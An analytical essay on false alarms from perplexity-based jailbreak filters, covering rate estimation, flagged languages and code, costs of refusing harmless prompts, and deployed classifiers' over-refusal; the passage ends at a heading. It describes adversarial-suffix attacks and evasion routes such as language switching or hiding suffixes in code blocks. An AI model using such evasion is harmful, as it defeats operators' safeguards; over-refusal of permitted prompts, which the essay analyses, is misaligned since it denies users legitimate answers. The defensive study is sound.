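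These prompts need to be different from the ones used to set the threshold. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, compares detectors at a false-positive rate of 1 percent and picks each threshold on the same harmless examples used in the test. It acknowledges that this favors the detectors, since a real deployment must pick the threshold in advance. An operator can set the threshold on one month's prompts and measure the rate on the next month's, which also gives an early sign of whether changes in traffic are raising the rate.

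Someone then has to read the flagged prompts and decide which were harmless. It's risky to assume that every prompt in a supposedly harmless collection is harmless, as NVIDIA's mislabeled examples show. Some flagged prompts will be harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. These need their own label because they are neither harmless nor jailbreaks. For disputed cases, an operator could copy Pratap and colleagues, who had three people check a subset of their automatic labels and settled disagreements by majority vote.

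Estimating the false-positive rate usually doesn't require reading the prompts that the filter let through. Suppose the filter flags 130 of 10,000 sampled prompts, and reviewers find that 12 of them are attacks and 118 are harmless. If the filter missed no attacks, there were 9,988 harmless prompts and the false-positive rate is 1.18 percent. If it missed 100 attacks, there were 9,888 harmless prompts and the rate is 1.19 percent. Missed attacks barely change the false-positive rate as long as attacks are a small part of the traffic, though they greatly affect the detection rate.

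How many prompts the sample needs depends on how low a rate the operator wants to establish. Suppose the filter flags none of n harmless prompts. If the true false-positive rate is p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of this happening is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5 percent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so

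$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a filter flags none of n harmless prompts, the upper bound on its false alarm rate is about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. If it flags none of the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, the operator can conclude only that the rate is below about 0.37 percent. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, the operator needs about 3,000 harmless prompts without a flag, and for 0.01 percent about 30,000. If the filter flags exactly one harmless prompt, the operator needs about 4,700 prompts to put the upper bound at 0.1 percent.

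The rule also applies to a threshold placed just above the highest score in a set of harmless prompts, as in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. The filter flags none of those prompts, but with 500 of them the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 0.6 percent.

When the filter does flag some harmless prompts, the operator can put an interval around the measured rate. Pratap and colleagues use the Wilson interval,

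$$\frac{2k+z^2\pm z\sqrt{z^2+4k\left(1-k/n\right)}}{2(n+z^2)}$$

where n is the number of harmless prompts, k is the number of them that the filter flags, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. They chose it because the more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rates close to zero. If the filter flags 3 of 3,000 harmless prompts, for example, the familiar formula gives an interval from −0.01 to 0.21 percent, although a rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval runs from 0.03 to 0.29 percent. So a measured rate of 0.1 percent on 3,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate almost three times as high.

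Both calculations assume that prompts are independent, which isn't quite true of real traffic. One person who pastes similar code into the chatbot forty times can produce forty false alarms with a single cause. The operator can limit this problem by sampling only one prompt per user, or with a bootstrap that draws whole users at random, with replacement, and recomputes the rate each time. *Passing the Test You Trained On* uses a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. For one of its test sets, it also reports the share of an agent's tasks in which a detector flagged at least one harmless text. The equivalent for a chatbot is the share of conversations with at least one false alarm, which reflects people's experience better than the rate per prompt.

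A single overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of users, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend auditing false-positive rates across languages and domains. Each group then needs a large enough sample. If 2 percent of a chatbot's prompts are in Finnish, a random sample of 3,000 will contain about 60 of them. Even if the filter flags none of the 60, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 5 percent for the Finnish rate, fifty times the bound for the whole sample.

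It's more efficient to sample each group separately, with perhaps 3,000 prompts from each language or type of task that matters. The operator can then report each group's rate and calculate the overall rate by weighting each group by its share of harmless traffic.

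## Which harmless prompts are flagged, and how to flag fewer

### Short replies, code and odd symbols

Alon and Kamfonas ran GPT-2 on 174,923 harmless prompts from seven sources to find out which kinds get high scores. They also ran it on their 1,407 machine-made attacks. Two-thirds of the harmless prompts came from Tapir, a set of instructions for training chatbots. Most of the others were science and reasoning questions, requests about Python code, or passages with a question attached. Only 6,994 were messages people sent to GPT-4 in conversation.

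Prompts in proper English generally scored well below the attacks. The harmless prompts with very high scores, some ten times higher than those of the attacks, were often very short. Single words and short phrases from conversations tended to score high, particularly if they contained non-English words, mathematics, code, misspellings or odd symbols.

Short prompts score high partly because the first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict. The language model has little context at that point to indicate the topic, and a short prompt has few later tokens to bring the average down.

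Scoring each message separately also removes the context that makes a reply predictable. "Yes" is one of the most predictable answers to "Should I use metric units?", but without the question, thousands of other words could begin a text just as well. The replies that GPT-2 couldn't score at all included "389", "conservative" and "sometimes", which presumably made sense after the previous message.

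### Adding length to the score

An attack with an optimized suffix is rarely that short, because it contains a complete request as well as the suffix. In this study the search started from 20 exclamation marks, and such searches normally keep the number of tokens fixed, so each attack had about 20 tokens of gibberish after the request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on each prompt's perplexity and its length in tokens.

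Their classifier, LightGBM, builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by earlier trees. One tree might check whether the perplexity is above 400 and then whether the prompt has more than 25 tokens. A plain perplexity threshold treats a four-token formula and a 50-token attack alike if their perplexities are equal, while the classifier can flag only the attack.

They trained the classifier on half of the attacks and 70 percent of the harmless prompts, tuned it on a validation set to maximize F2, and tested it on a quarter of the attacks and 15 percent of the harmless prompts. Excluding handwritten jailbreaks, the classifier's F2 on the test set was 99.1 percent, compared with 91.6 percent for a plain perplexity threshold of 1,000 and 87.0 percent for a threshold of 400.

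We can estimate the number of false alarms, FP, from these scores. The classifier caught 355 machine-made attacks and missed 4, so the F-score formula with β = 2 gives

$$0.991 \approx \frac{5 \times 355}{5 \times 355 + 4 \times 4 + FP}$$

Allowing for rounding, FP must be 0 or 1. The classifier also missed all 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, and its F2 with those included was 94.2 percent, which requires FP to be 1 or 2. Both scores are therefore possible only if there was exactly one false alarm. The test set held 15 percent of the harmless prompts, or about 26,200, so the false-positive rate was about 0.004 percent.

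For the plain thresholds, the number of attacks caught is also unknown. But each threshold has two published scores, one with the handwritten jailbreaks and one without. We can estimate both unknowns from these scores if we assume that no handwritten jailbreak crossed the threshold, which is reasonable because their perplexities were like those of regular text.

| Filter | F2 without handwritten jailbreaks | Machine-made attacks caught, of 359 | Estimated false alarms, of about 26,200 | Estimated false-positive rate |
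|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and length | 99.1% | 355 | 1 | 0.004% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 91.6% | 327–341 (estimate) | 20–90 | 0.1–0.3% |
| Perplexity above 400 | 87.0% | 351–359 (estimate) | 230–270 | 0.9–1.0% |

Even with a threshold of 400, the filter seems to have flagged only about 1 percent of the harmless prompts, far fewer than the 6.29 percent that Jain and colleagues measured for their plain filter. Alon and Kamfonas still concluded that a perplexity filter alone would risk a high false-positive rate, which is consistent with the low overall rate if the false alarms were concentrated in a small part of the test set. Messages from real conversations made up only 4 percent of the harmless prompts, or about 1,050 of those in the test set. In the extreme case where all 250 or so false alarms came from these messages, the filter would have flagged about a quarter of them.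 A chatbot that mostly receives such messages could then have a false-positive rate much higher than 1 percent.

The classifier's near-perfect score also calls for caution because all the machine-made attacks came from one program, run against one model with the same starting suffix. They covered only 67 harmful requests, with about 20 suffixes for each, so most requests probably appeared in both the training and the test data. An attacker who used a much shorter suffix could produce prompts that are hard for the classifier to tell apart from harmless short ones. No score of this kind can detect fluent jailbreaks. The perplexity filter that Pratap and colleagues audited in 2026 detected none in 3,000 test records.

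Adding length also does not help with harmless prompts that are both long and high in perplexity, such as a pasted block of unusual code or a paragraph in a language the reference model predicts poorly.

### Languages other than English

Boreiko and colleagues measured how much a prompt's language affects the results of their word-pair filter, which passes 99.9 percent of windows of ordinary text. They translated 300 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests for testing chatbots, into twelve languages and ran them through the filter. The requests had no jailbreak attached, and the filter's score depends only on how common each pair of tokens is, so we expect similar results for harmless requests of the same length and style.

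| Language | Share rejected | Language | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Russian | 1.0% |
| Polish | 52.3% | English (original) | 0.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| French | 37.7% | Korean | 0.0% |
| German | 29.0% | Chinese | 0.0% |
| Spanish | 26.3% | | |

The word-pair table comes from a dataset that is officially English-only, so it's not surprising that the filter rejects prompts in other languages more often. Boreiko and colleagues emphasize morphology, the way a language builds words out of parts. A Finnish noun, for example, can take many endings, which produces many rare combinations of tokens. Rejection rates averaged 41.8 percent across the six languages they class as morphologically hard and 15.5 percent across the six they class as simple.

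However, the alphabet fits the results better. The filter rejected at least 17 percent of requests in each of the eight foreign languages that use the Latin alphabet, and at most 1 percent in each of the four that don't. It rejected 1.0 percent in Russian, which is in the "hard" group, and 37.7 percent in French, which is in the "simple" group.

The way the filter handles missing pairs may explain this. Because of the 1 added to every count, if token a occurs C(a) times but never before token b, the probability of b after a is roughly

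$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{1}{C(a) + 32{,}000}$$

where 32,000 is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The tokenizer splits Finnish or French words into fragments that are often common in English but seldom occur in that order. If the first fragment occurs ten million times, a missing pair has a surprise of about 16 nats, and a few such pairs are enough to put a window over the threshold. But if the first token hardly ever occurs in the dataset, the surprise of a missing pair is only about 10.4 nats. A window made up entirely of such pairs has a perplexity of about 32,000, which is *below* the threshold of 38,276.

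If this explanation is right, the filter may flag almost nothing written in Korean or Chinese script, including gibberish, so the zeros for those languages don't show that it can recognize ordinary Korean or Chinese.

A neural reference model such as GPT-2 may not show the same pattern, but it splits text very differently depending on the language. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a three-character Chinese greeting that GPT-2's tokenizer splits into six tokens. At that rate, a ten-token window covers five Chinese characters, compared with seven or eight English words. Alshaalan and Rodrigues left Finnish and Swahili out of their stress test of unusually surprising harmless prompts to avoid extreme tokenization effects, so their false-positive rates of 37 to 99 percent don't include two of the languages most likely to cause trouble.

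A filter can have a low overall false-positive rate and still flag most of the harmless prompts in one language. If 98 percent of a chatbot's harmless prompts are in English and 2 percent are in Finnish, and the filter flags them at the rates in the table, the overall false-positive rate is about 1.7 percent, which an operator might well accept. But the filter would flag about two in three of the Finnish prompts, and these would make up more than four-fifths of all false alarms. If the chatbot refused to answer flagged prompts, and each Finnish prompt had the same independent chance of being flagged, only about one in 300 Finnish speakers could send five prompts without a refusal.

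### Setting a minimum length

The simplest way to stop false alarms on one-word replies is to leave them unscored. One of NVIDIA's checks skips all prompts of 20 words or fewer. A fixed minimum length is cruder than a classifier that uses length, but it needs no training data and is easy to explain.

NVIDIA measures the minimum prompt length in strings separated by spaces, but Chinese and Japanese normally don't put spaces between words. A whole paragraph of Chinese may therefore count as a single word and never be checked. That prevents false alarms for Chinese speakers, but it also exempts any attack written without spaces. Counting tokens avoids this problem, though the same minimum then corresponds to much less text in some languages than in others.

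An attacker can try to stay below any minimum length. Jain and colleagues tested attack strings as short as five tokens, and a ten-word request followed by such a string could easily fall under a 20-word minimum. A low minimum is safer than a high one because it leaves the attacker fewer tokens to use. A minimum doesn't prevent false alarms on long prompts that are written in Finnish or contain pasted code.

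### Scoring a message in its conversation

An operator can instead give the reference model the earlier conversation and average the surprise over only the new message. If c is the conversation so far and x is a new message of n tokens, the score is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x \mid c) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

This works even for a one-token reply, because the first token now has something before it. If the model assigns "yes" a probability of 0.4 after the chatbot's question, the reply has a perplexity of 2.5. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use part of this idea by placing the system prompt before each user message and averaging over the message alone.

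The extra computation is again small if the protected chatbot is also the reference model. GPT-2 can take in only 1,024 tokens, so a filter that uses it would have to drop the older parts of a long conversation. The operator also needs to set a new threshold using complete conversations, because separate prompts don't show how ordinary replies score in context.

Context can also help attackers, because language models are very good at predicting repetition. In Alon and Kamfonas's data, prompts that still contained the starting row of exclamation marks had perplexities below 18. A gibberish string could likewise score low if it had already appeared in the conversation, for example in a document the user asked the chatbot to summarize. The operator would therefore have to score documents and other outside text when they first arrive, and keep any flag for the rest of the conversation.

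Filtering only the first message of each conversation would also avoid flagging most one-word replies. Alon and Kamfonas plotted opening messages separately because these are more like the attacks they studied. But checking only first messages is a weak defense, because an attacker can open with a greeting and send the attack in the next message.

### Thresholds for each language and type of content

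Developers of training data for language models have faced a similar problem, because a quality filter designed for English can remove good text in other languages. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a system for filtering multilingual web text, compares several ways to adapt an English threshold to another language. One sets the threshold so that the filter removes the same share of text as in English. Another multiplies the English threshold by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

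Both methods could work for a perplexity filter. Suppose the English threshold is 1,000 and flags 1 percent of harmless prompts, and the median perplexity is 40 in English and 200 in Finnish. The ratio method multiplies the English threshold by five, which gives a Finnish threshold of 5,000. It requires only enough Finnish prompts to estimate the median, but the false-positive rate could be well above or below 1 percent. Matching the share sets the Finnish rate at 1 percent, but it takes many more prompts to reliably estimate the cutoff for the top 1 percent of scores.

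*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, shows why someone should also read what the filter flags. Its developers set a perplexity threshold for each language at the 80th percentile of a clean validation set. They then inspected the results by hand and raised the threshold for languages in which the filter was flagging good text. An 80th-percentile threshold would be far too strict for a chatbot because it flags a fifth of clean text, which does much less harm to a training dataset than to users.

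The filter has to identify a prompt's language before it can apply such thresholds. For non-Latin scripts, Zychlinski and Kainan propose a test that takes little compute and uses GPT-2's tokenizer. It decodes each token separately, adds up the lengths of the results, and divides by the length of the original text. The ratio is 1 for ordinary English and above 1 for Chinese or Arabic. The test can't distinguish Finnish from English, though, so an operator would need a language classifier for the languages with the highest rejection rates in the word-pair test.

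Attackers can choose their language and will tend to choose the one with the loosest threshold. A prompt might open with several sentences of Finnish, so that the filter applies the Finnish threshold, and end with a gibberish suffix that would have failed the English one. Scoring each stretch by its own language would help, but the language of a short stretch is hard to identify, and gibberish doesn't belong to any language.

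Switching languages may make an attack less likely to succeed. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google researchers translated readable English attacks into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. Translation lowered the success rate of 74 percent of the attacks but raised it for some that had been weak in English, especially when translated into Chinese. The researchers call this a baseline rather than a systematic study, and it didn't involve gibberish suffixes, so it gives only a rough idea of how much switching languages would weaken an attack.

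A separate, higher threshold for code or mathematics would spare programmers and others many false alarms, but attackers could exploit it, for example by putting the suffix in a code block. The alternative is to use a reference model trained on plenty of code, so that ordinary code scores lower and needs no special threshold. Boreiko and colleagues, whose word-pair table covers code and Reddit posts, found that effective attacks used pairs that were rare in the table or absent from it, including pairs specific to Reddit or code. Broader data reduces false alarms on unusual text, but it also gives attackers more text that can pass the filter.

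### A multilingual reference model

Reference models trained on more multilingual text should assign lower perplexity to ordinary Finnish or Polish, which reduces false alarms without a separate threshold for each language. Boreiko and colleagues recommend balancing the languages in the training data better and using tokenizers that suit each language, since tokenizers designed around English can make a model much worse at predicting other languages.

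There is little direct evidence that this reduces false alarms. Half of the harmless prompts in the main test by Alshaalan and Rodrigues came from a multilingual set of questions. With Qwen2.5-7B, which has broad multilingual training, the best windowed filter scored a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt 91 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent with Llama-2-7B. But Vicuna-7B, a descendant of the Llama models, reached 85 percent, and the harmless prompts were different for each model, so the gap between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B may have little to do with languages.

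Multilingual models also handle some languages better than others. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compares a new jailbreak detector with 14 others. Detectors based on GPT and Claude models performed steadily across languages, but most of the others did well in English and much worse in languages with little available text. These detectors don't use perplexity, so their results don't measure how many false alarms a perplexity filter would raise. But the likely cause is too little training text in those languages, which would also affect a filter's reference model.

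A multilingual model could also give some attacks slightly lower perplexity. Google researchers published gibberish attack strings that contain the Spanish word "ingresar" and the French word "Alors" among English ones. A model trained on all three languages would probably assign each word a higher probability, though the jumps between languages should remain improbable. People who mix languages make the same jumps in harmless messages, so operators should include such messages when they set the threshold.

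### Requiring a longer run of surprise

Alshaalan and Rodrigues propose another remedy, a filter that keeps a running total and is rarely set off by isolated odd words. The total normally tracks the chatbot's uncertainty, but they also tried adding up how surprising the tokens themselves were. On Llama-2-7B, this version reached an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the best windowed filter. An operator can therefore keep the usual token scores and change only how the filter combines them.

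The operator can also subtract a small fixed amount from the total at every token. The total then falls faster during ordinary text, which reduces false alarms from text that is slightly but persistently odd. But the subtraction also makes attacks harder to detect, especially fluent ones, because they build up the total more slowly than gibberish does. In tests with the uncertainty score, subtracting 0.5 lowered the average F1 across six models from 0.81 to 0.77.

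Language remains a difficulty because the method uses the system prompt as its baseline for normal text. If the system prompt is in English, a long message in Finnish could look like the kind of lasting change the method is meant to detect. Alshaalan and Rodrigues warn that harmless prompts unlike the baseline could cause false alarms, but their stress test did not include Finnish, so the size of this effect is unknown.

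## What a false-alarm rate costs at scale

### A million prompts a day

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts a day, 1,000 of them carry an optimized suffix, and the filter catches every one. If the chatbot refuses every flagged prompt, then at the 8.87 percent false-positive rate that Jain and colleagues measured for their windowed filter, it refuses about 88,600 harmless prompts a day, or about 89 for each attack it stops.

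The table repeats the calculation for lower false-positive rates. The third row uses the rates for NVIDIA's check on the beginning and end of a prompt.

| False-positive rate | Attacks a day | Detection rate | Harmless prompts refused | Precision | Harmless prompts refused per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.87% | 1,000 | 100% | 88,600 | 1.1% | 89 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 50% | 1 |
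| 0.04% | 1,000 | 98% | 400 | 71% | 0.4 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 100% | 1,000 | 1% | 100 |

If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the number in the last column is

$$k = \frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,d}$$

and precision is 1/(1 + k). Since d can't exceed 1, an operator who wants at least half of all refusals to hit attacks needs a false-positive rate about as low as the base rate, or lower.

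The second and fourth rows describe the same filter and differ only in the number of attacks. An operator with no estimate of how many attacks arrive therefore can't tell whether a 0.1 percent false-positive rate is good enough.

Judging an alarm without considering how common attacks are is called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the classic account of the problem in computer security. He imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, 20 of them from break-ins. If a system caught all 20 and falsely flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it falsely flagged one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real.

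The mix of harmless inputs also affects precision. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. When 2 percent of the agent's runs were attacks, one detector built to spot hijacked agents had a precision of 11.7 percent if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9 percent if they all looked suspicious.

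On real traffic, the false-positive rate can be much higher than planned. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set windowed filters on four chat models to flag 5 percent of the instructions in Dolly, a curated collection. The same filters flagged between 12.2 and 17.4 percent of harmless messages from two collections of real users' prompts. The team based the thresholds on only 200 instructions, but estimated that chance alone would rarely push the rate above about 9 percent. In the million-prompt example, an operator who planned to refuse 50,000 harmless prompts a day would instead refuse between 122,000 and 174,000.

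Setting the thresholds on real messages worked much better. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this, aiming for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, the filters flagged between 0.4 and 1.6 percent of other real messages. Even at 0.4 percent, the filters would refuse about 4,000 harmless messages a day.

### What one user experiences

If each harmless prompt has the same independent chance f of a refusal, someone who sends n prompts has a chance of

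$$1-(1-f)^n$$

of getting at least one. At 6.29 percent, the average for Jain and colleagues' plain filter, a person who sends 20 prompts has about a 73 percent chance of a refusal. At 0.1 percent the chance is 2 percent. Low rates still add up for regular users, though. Someone who sends 400 prompts in a month has a 33 percent chance of at least one refusal at 0.1 percent, and 15 percent at 0.04 percent.

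False alarms aren't independent in practice, because the filter tends to flag the same people repeatedly. Suppose a tenth of users write mostly in Finnish or paste a lot of unusual code, and the filter flags half of their prompts. For the average to stay at 6.29 percent, the rate for everyone else must be about 1.4 percent. Over 20 prompts, nearly everyone in the first group gets at least one refusal, compared with a quarter of the other users. That makes about 33 percent of all users, instead of the 73 percent expected if false alarms were independent.

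For a given average rate, differences between users can only lower the share who ever get a refusal. The total number of refusals stays the same, so those who are affected get more of them. In this example, a tenth of the users get about four-fifths of all refusals, and each of these users loses about ten answers out of 20. An operator who looks only at the share of users affected could mistake this for an improvement.

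Agents have a related problem, because a single task can involve many inputs the user never sees, such as emails, search results and database records. *Passing the Test You Trained On* measured how often false alarms would stop an agent if a detector checked every tool output and one flag was enough to end the task. The test used 339 harmless outputs from 97 tasks, or about 3.5 per task. The detectors were prompt-injection classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for a perplexity filter.

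| Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped | Tasks stopped if errors were independent and each task had 3.5 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 17.5% | 21% |
| 12.1% | 34.0% | 36% |
| 29.5% | 59.8% | 71% |

The measured figures are a little lower than the formula predicts, as we would expect if false alarms cluster in certain tasks. Differences in the number of outputs per task also explain some of the gap. Longer tasks are more likely to trigger a false alarm. An agent that reads 50 inputs has a 39 percent chance of at least one when the rate is 1 percent per input, and a 5 percent chance when the rate is 0.1 percent.

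Tool outputs also look very different from ordinary prose. One detector in the test flagged 0.5 percent of web pages but 30.1 percent of the harmless tool outputs, so an operator can't use a rate measured on people's messages to predict the rate for an agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the two-stage check on its programming agent wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, and that even this would be a serious usability problem if each error ended the session. If errors were independent, a session with 100 checked actions would have a 33 percent chance of ending that way.

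### When refusing is worth the cost

Let H be the harm done when the chatbot answers an attack, a the attack success rate without the filter, and c the average cost of refusing a harmless prompt. Stopping one attack prevents an expected harm of aH and requires k harmless refusals, so refusing flagged prompts is worthwhile only if

$$aH > kc, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \frac{H}{c} > \frac{k}{a}$$

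The attack success rate belongs in the rule because a chatbot with good safety training would refuse many of the attacks even without a filter. In Jain and colleagues' test, the suffixes succeeded 96 percent of the time on Guanaco and 4 percent of the time on ChatGLM. With 89 harmless prompts refused per attack, for the filter to do more good than harm, an answered attack would have to do more than 92 times as much harm as refusing a harmless prompt on Guanaco, and more than 2,200 times as much on ChatGLM. H should also exclude any harm the attacker could have done just as easily with a search engine.

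The rule doesn't require most flagged prompts to be attacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a paper on detecting hackers, points out that even when a good system raises an alarm, the user may still be at least as likely to be a normal user as a hacker. Acting on every alarm is then costly, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. If answering an attack prompt does 1,000 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, a precision of 1 percent can be acceptable.

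However, k is an average over all the attacks a filter stops. An operator choosing between two filters or thresholds needs to compare the extra attacks stopped with the extra harmless prompts refused. In the first and third rows of the table of a million prompts, the filter with the 8.87 percent rate stops 20 more attacks a day than the one with the 0.04 percent rate, but refuses about 88,200 more harmless prompts, or about 4,400 for each extra attack stopped. The filter with the lower rate stops most of the attacks that the other does, with a small fraction of the false refusals. The two rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it is the strongest reason not to block prompts at a false-positive rate near one in ten.

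### What a harmless refusal costs

Jain and colleagues, Alon and Kamfonas, and NVIDIA counted how many harmless prompts the perplexity filters they tested flagged, but didn't estimate what each false alarm costs. The best evidence on cost comes from other kinds of filters.

The most direct harm from a false alarm is that the user doesn't get an answer. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 93.18 percent, but only 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. Some of those refusals were probably intentional, since Anthropic had chosen to block most biology. The result still gives a good idea of how many answers a filter can withhold from people in one field.

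Users may also try again after a refusal, but resending the same prompt doesn't help because a perplexity filter gives the same text the same score every time. A user who doesn't know that a formula or a misspelling set off the filter has to guess what to change. Anthropic reports that its programming agent usually needs only one retry after a wrongly blocked action, because the agent gets the reason for the block and finds another way. There is no comparable figure for people, nor for the support requests that refusals generate.

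Human review is expensive at high false-positive rates. If a reviewer needs one minute per flagged prompt, the 89,600 daily flags in the first example would take about 1,490 hours to review, which would require nearly 190 people working eight-hour shifts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, four people would be enough.

The reviewers may also stop paying attention. Axelsson cites studies of alarms in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggest that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. In the first example, almost 99 percent would be false. He acknowledges that nobody had done such experiments in computer security. More recently, users of Anthropic's programming agent approved 93 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic describes this as approval fatigue, though the users may have been right to approve so many if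 most requests were harmless.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* offers somewhat better evidence. It compares the automatic check with manual approval using a study of 1,053 paid testers, attack exercises and an analysis of real sessions. The automatic check did as well or better on every measure. This suggests that people who face frequent requests aren't very reliable reviewers, but it doesn't show how much fatigue contributes.

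Lost users are the hardest cost to measure. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, reported complaints from customers whose harmless questions the model refused. Fortune (2026) quoted an Anthropic spokesperson warning that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Neither article gives the number of customers who left, and complaints are a poor substitute for it because some people leave without complaining and others complain but stay.

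### What deployed systems accept

Companies' choices give a rough idea of what they think users will tolerate. The most useful figures come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, language models trained to recognize requests and answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They don't use perplexity. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first versions, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes later ones.

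| System | Share of real traffic refused | Refusals per million | Anthropic researchers' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | About 44% | 440,000 | Impractically high |
| Improved version, 2025 | 1.74% | 17,400 | Acceptable |
| Version for chemical weapons only, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more than without it | 3,800 | Viable in 2025, but a limit on deployment in 2026 |
| Production version, 2026 | 0.05% | 500 | Suitable for production |

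The 0.38-point increase comes from 5,000 randomly chosen conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals and is fairly uncertain. It is also measured per conversation, while the 2026 figure is per query. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so here too one group of users is worse off than the average. Cunningham and colleagues got the 2026 figure by running the system on a month of real traffic without letting it affect the answers. Three other versions they compared had rates between 0.036 and 0.073 percent.

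Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged ordinary instructions at about 23 times the rate that Anthropic's researchers considered viable in 2025, and about 180 times the rate of the 2026 system. The gap in false alarms may be wider, because the refusals on real traffic include refusals of any genuine attacks. These are one company's judgments about acceptable refusal rates, and its classifiers protect against unusually serious harms. An operator whose filter mostly stops less dangerous requests has less reason to accept as many refusals.

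Fable 5 launched with a much looser standard. Claburn quotes Anthropic saying that its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, but users still complained. A session usually contains several prompts, so the rate per prompt was probably well below 5 percent. If every session had 20 prompts and errors were independent, 5 percent of sessions would correspond to about 0.26 percent of prompts.

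Some published tests report false-positive rates near one in ten. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured rates of 5 to 14 percent for five safety filters and 100 percent for a sixth. They wrote each harmless prompt to match the topic of a harmful one, for example by asking how bomb technology has evolved instead of how to make a bomb, so we expect much lower rates on everyday prompts.

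### Where a higher rate may be tolerable

A very large H can justify refusing many harmless prompts, and Anthropic made this argument for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users, because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay general access by weeks or months. An update in August 2026 cut blocked biology queries by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

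The high rate was easier to accept in that decision because the refusals fell mainly on one dangerous subject and a less capable model answered the blocked queries. A perplexity filter works without regard to a prompt's subject, so it would refuse recipes and spreadsheet formulas to prevent an attack about weapons. An operator could limit the damage by applying a strict threshold only when another check finds that the prompt concerns a dangerous subject.

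A high base rate has a similar effect to a large H. If a service came under heavy attack and one prompt in ten carried an optimized suffix, a filter with the 8.87 percent rate would refuse only about 0.8 harmless prompts for each attack it stopped, a precision of 56 percent. The service might reasonably use a strict threshold for a few hours during such an attack and then return to the usual one.

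Small, specialized services can sometimes accept a higher false-positive rate because each refusal does little harm. For example, an English-language assistant might answer 2,000 questions a day from a company's employees about expense rules. At a rate of 1 percent, it would refuse about 20 harmless questions a day, which a colleague could answer by phone. At 8.87 percent, it would refuse about 177, which would probably keep several colleagues busy. Such a service rarely needs to accept that many, because its prompts are short, similar and in one language, so a few thousand of them are enough to set a threshold with a much lower rate.

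## What the filter catches in return

### The 2023 results

In the test by Jain and colleagues, the plain and windowed perplexity filters both caught essentially all of the optimized suffixes from the July 2023 attack. Without a filter, those suffixes succeeded 79 percent of the time on Vicuna and 70 percent on Falcon.

Jain and colleagues also tried attacks tuned to have lower perplexity. With mild tuning, nearly all of these got past the plain filter, but only about 20 percent got past the windowed one. The tuning also weakened the attacks, and heavily tuned ones succeeded less often than the same harmful request with nothing attached. The best variant succeeded 52 percent of the time and got past the windowed filter 32 percent of the time. If these outcomes were independent, about 17 percent of attempts would have done both.

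This surprised people who knew that researchers had repeatedly broken similar detectors in image recognition. An attacker can change every pixel of an image by a tiny amount, but has to replace text one whole token at a time, which makes the search slow and clumsy. Jain and colleagues concluded that the available programs for optimizing text were too weak to break even a simple perplexity filter. They wrote that this weakness "may rapidly change in the future. Or it may not." They also argued that real attackers rarely know the details of a company's filter, so a defense can be useful even if a fully informed attacker could beat it.

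### Attacks adapted to the filter

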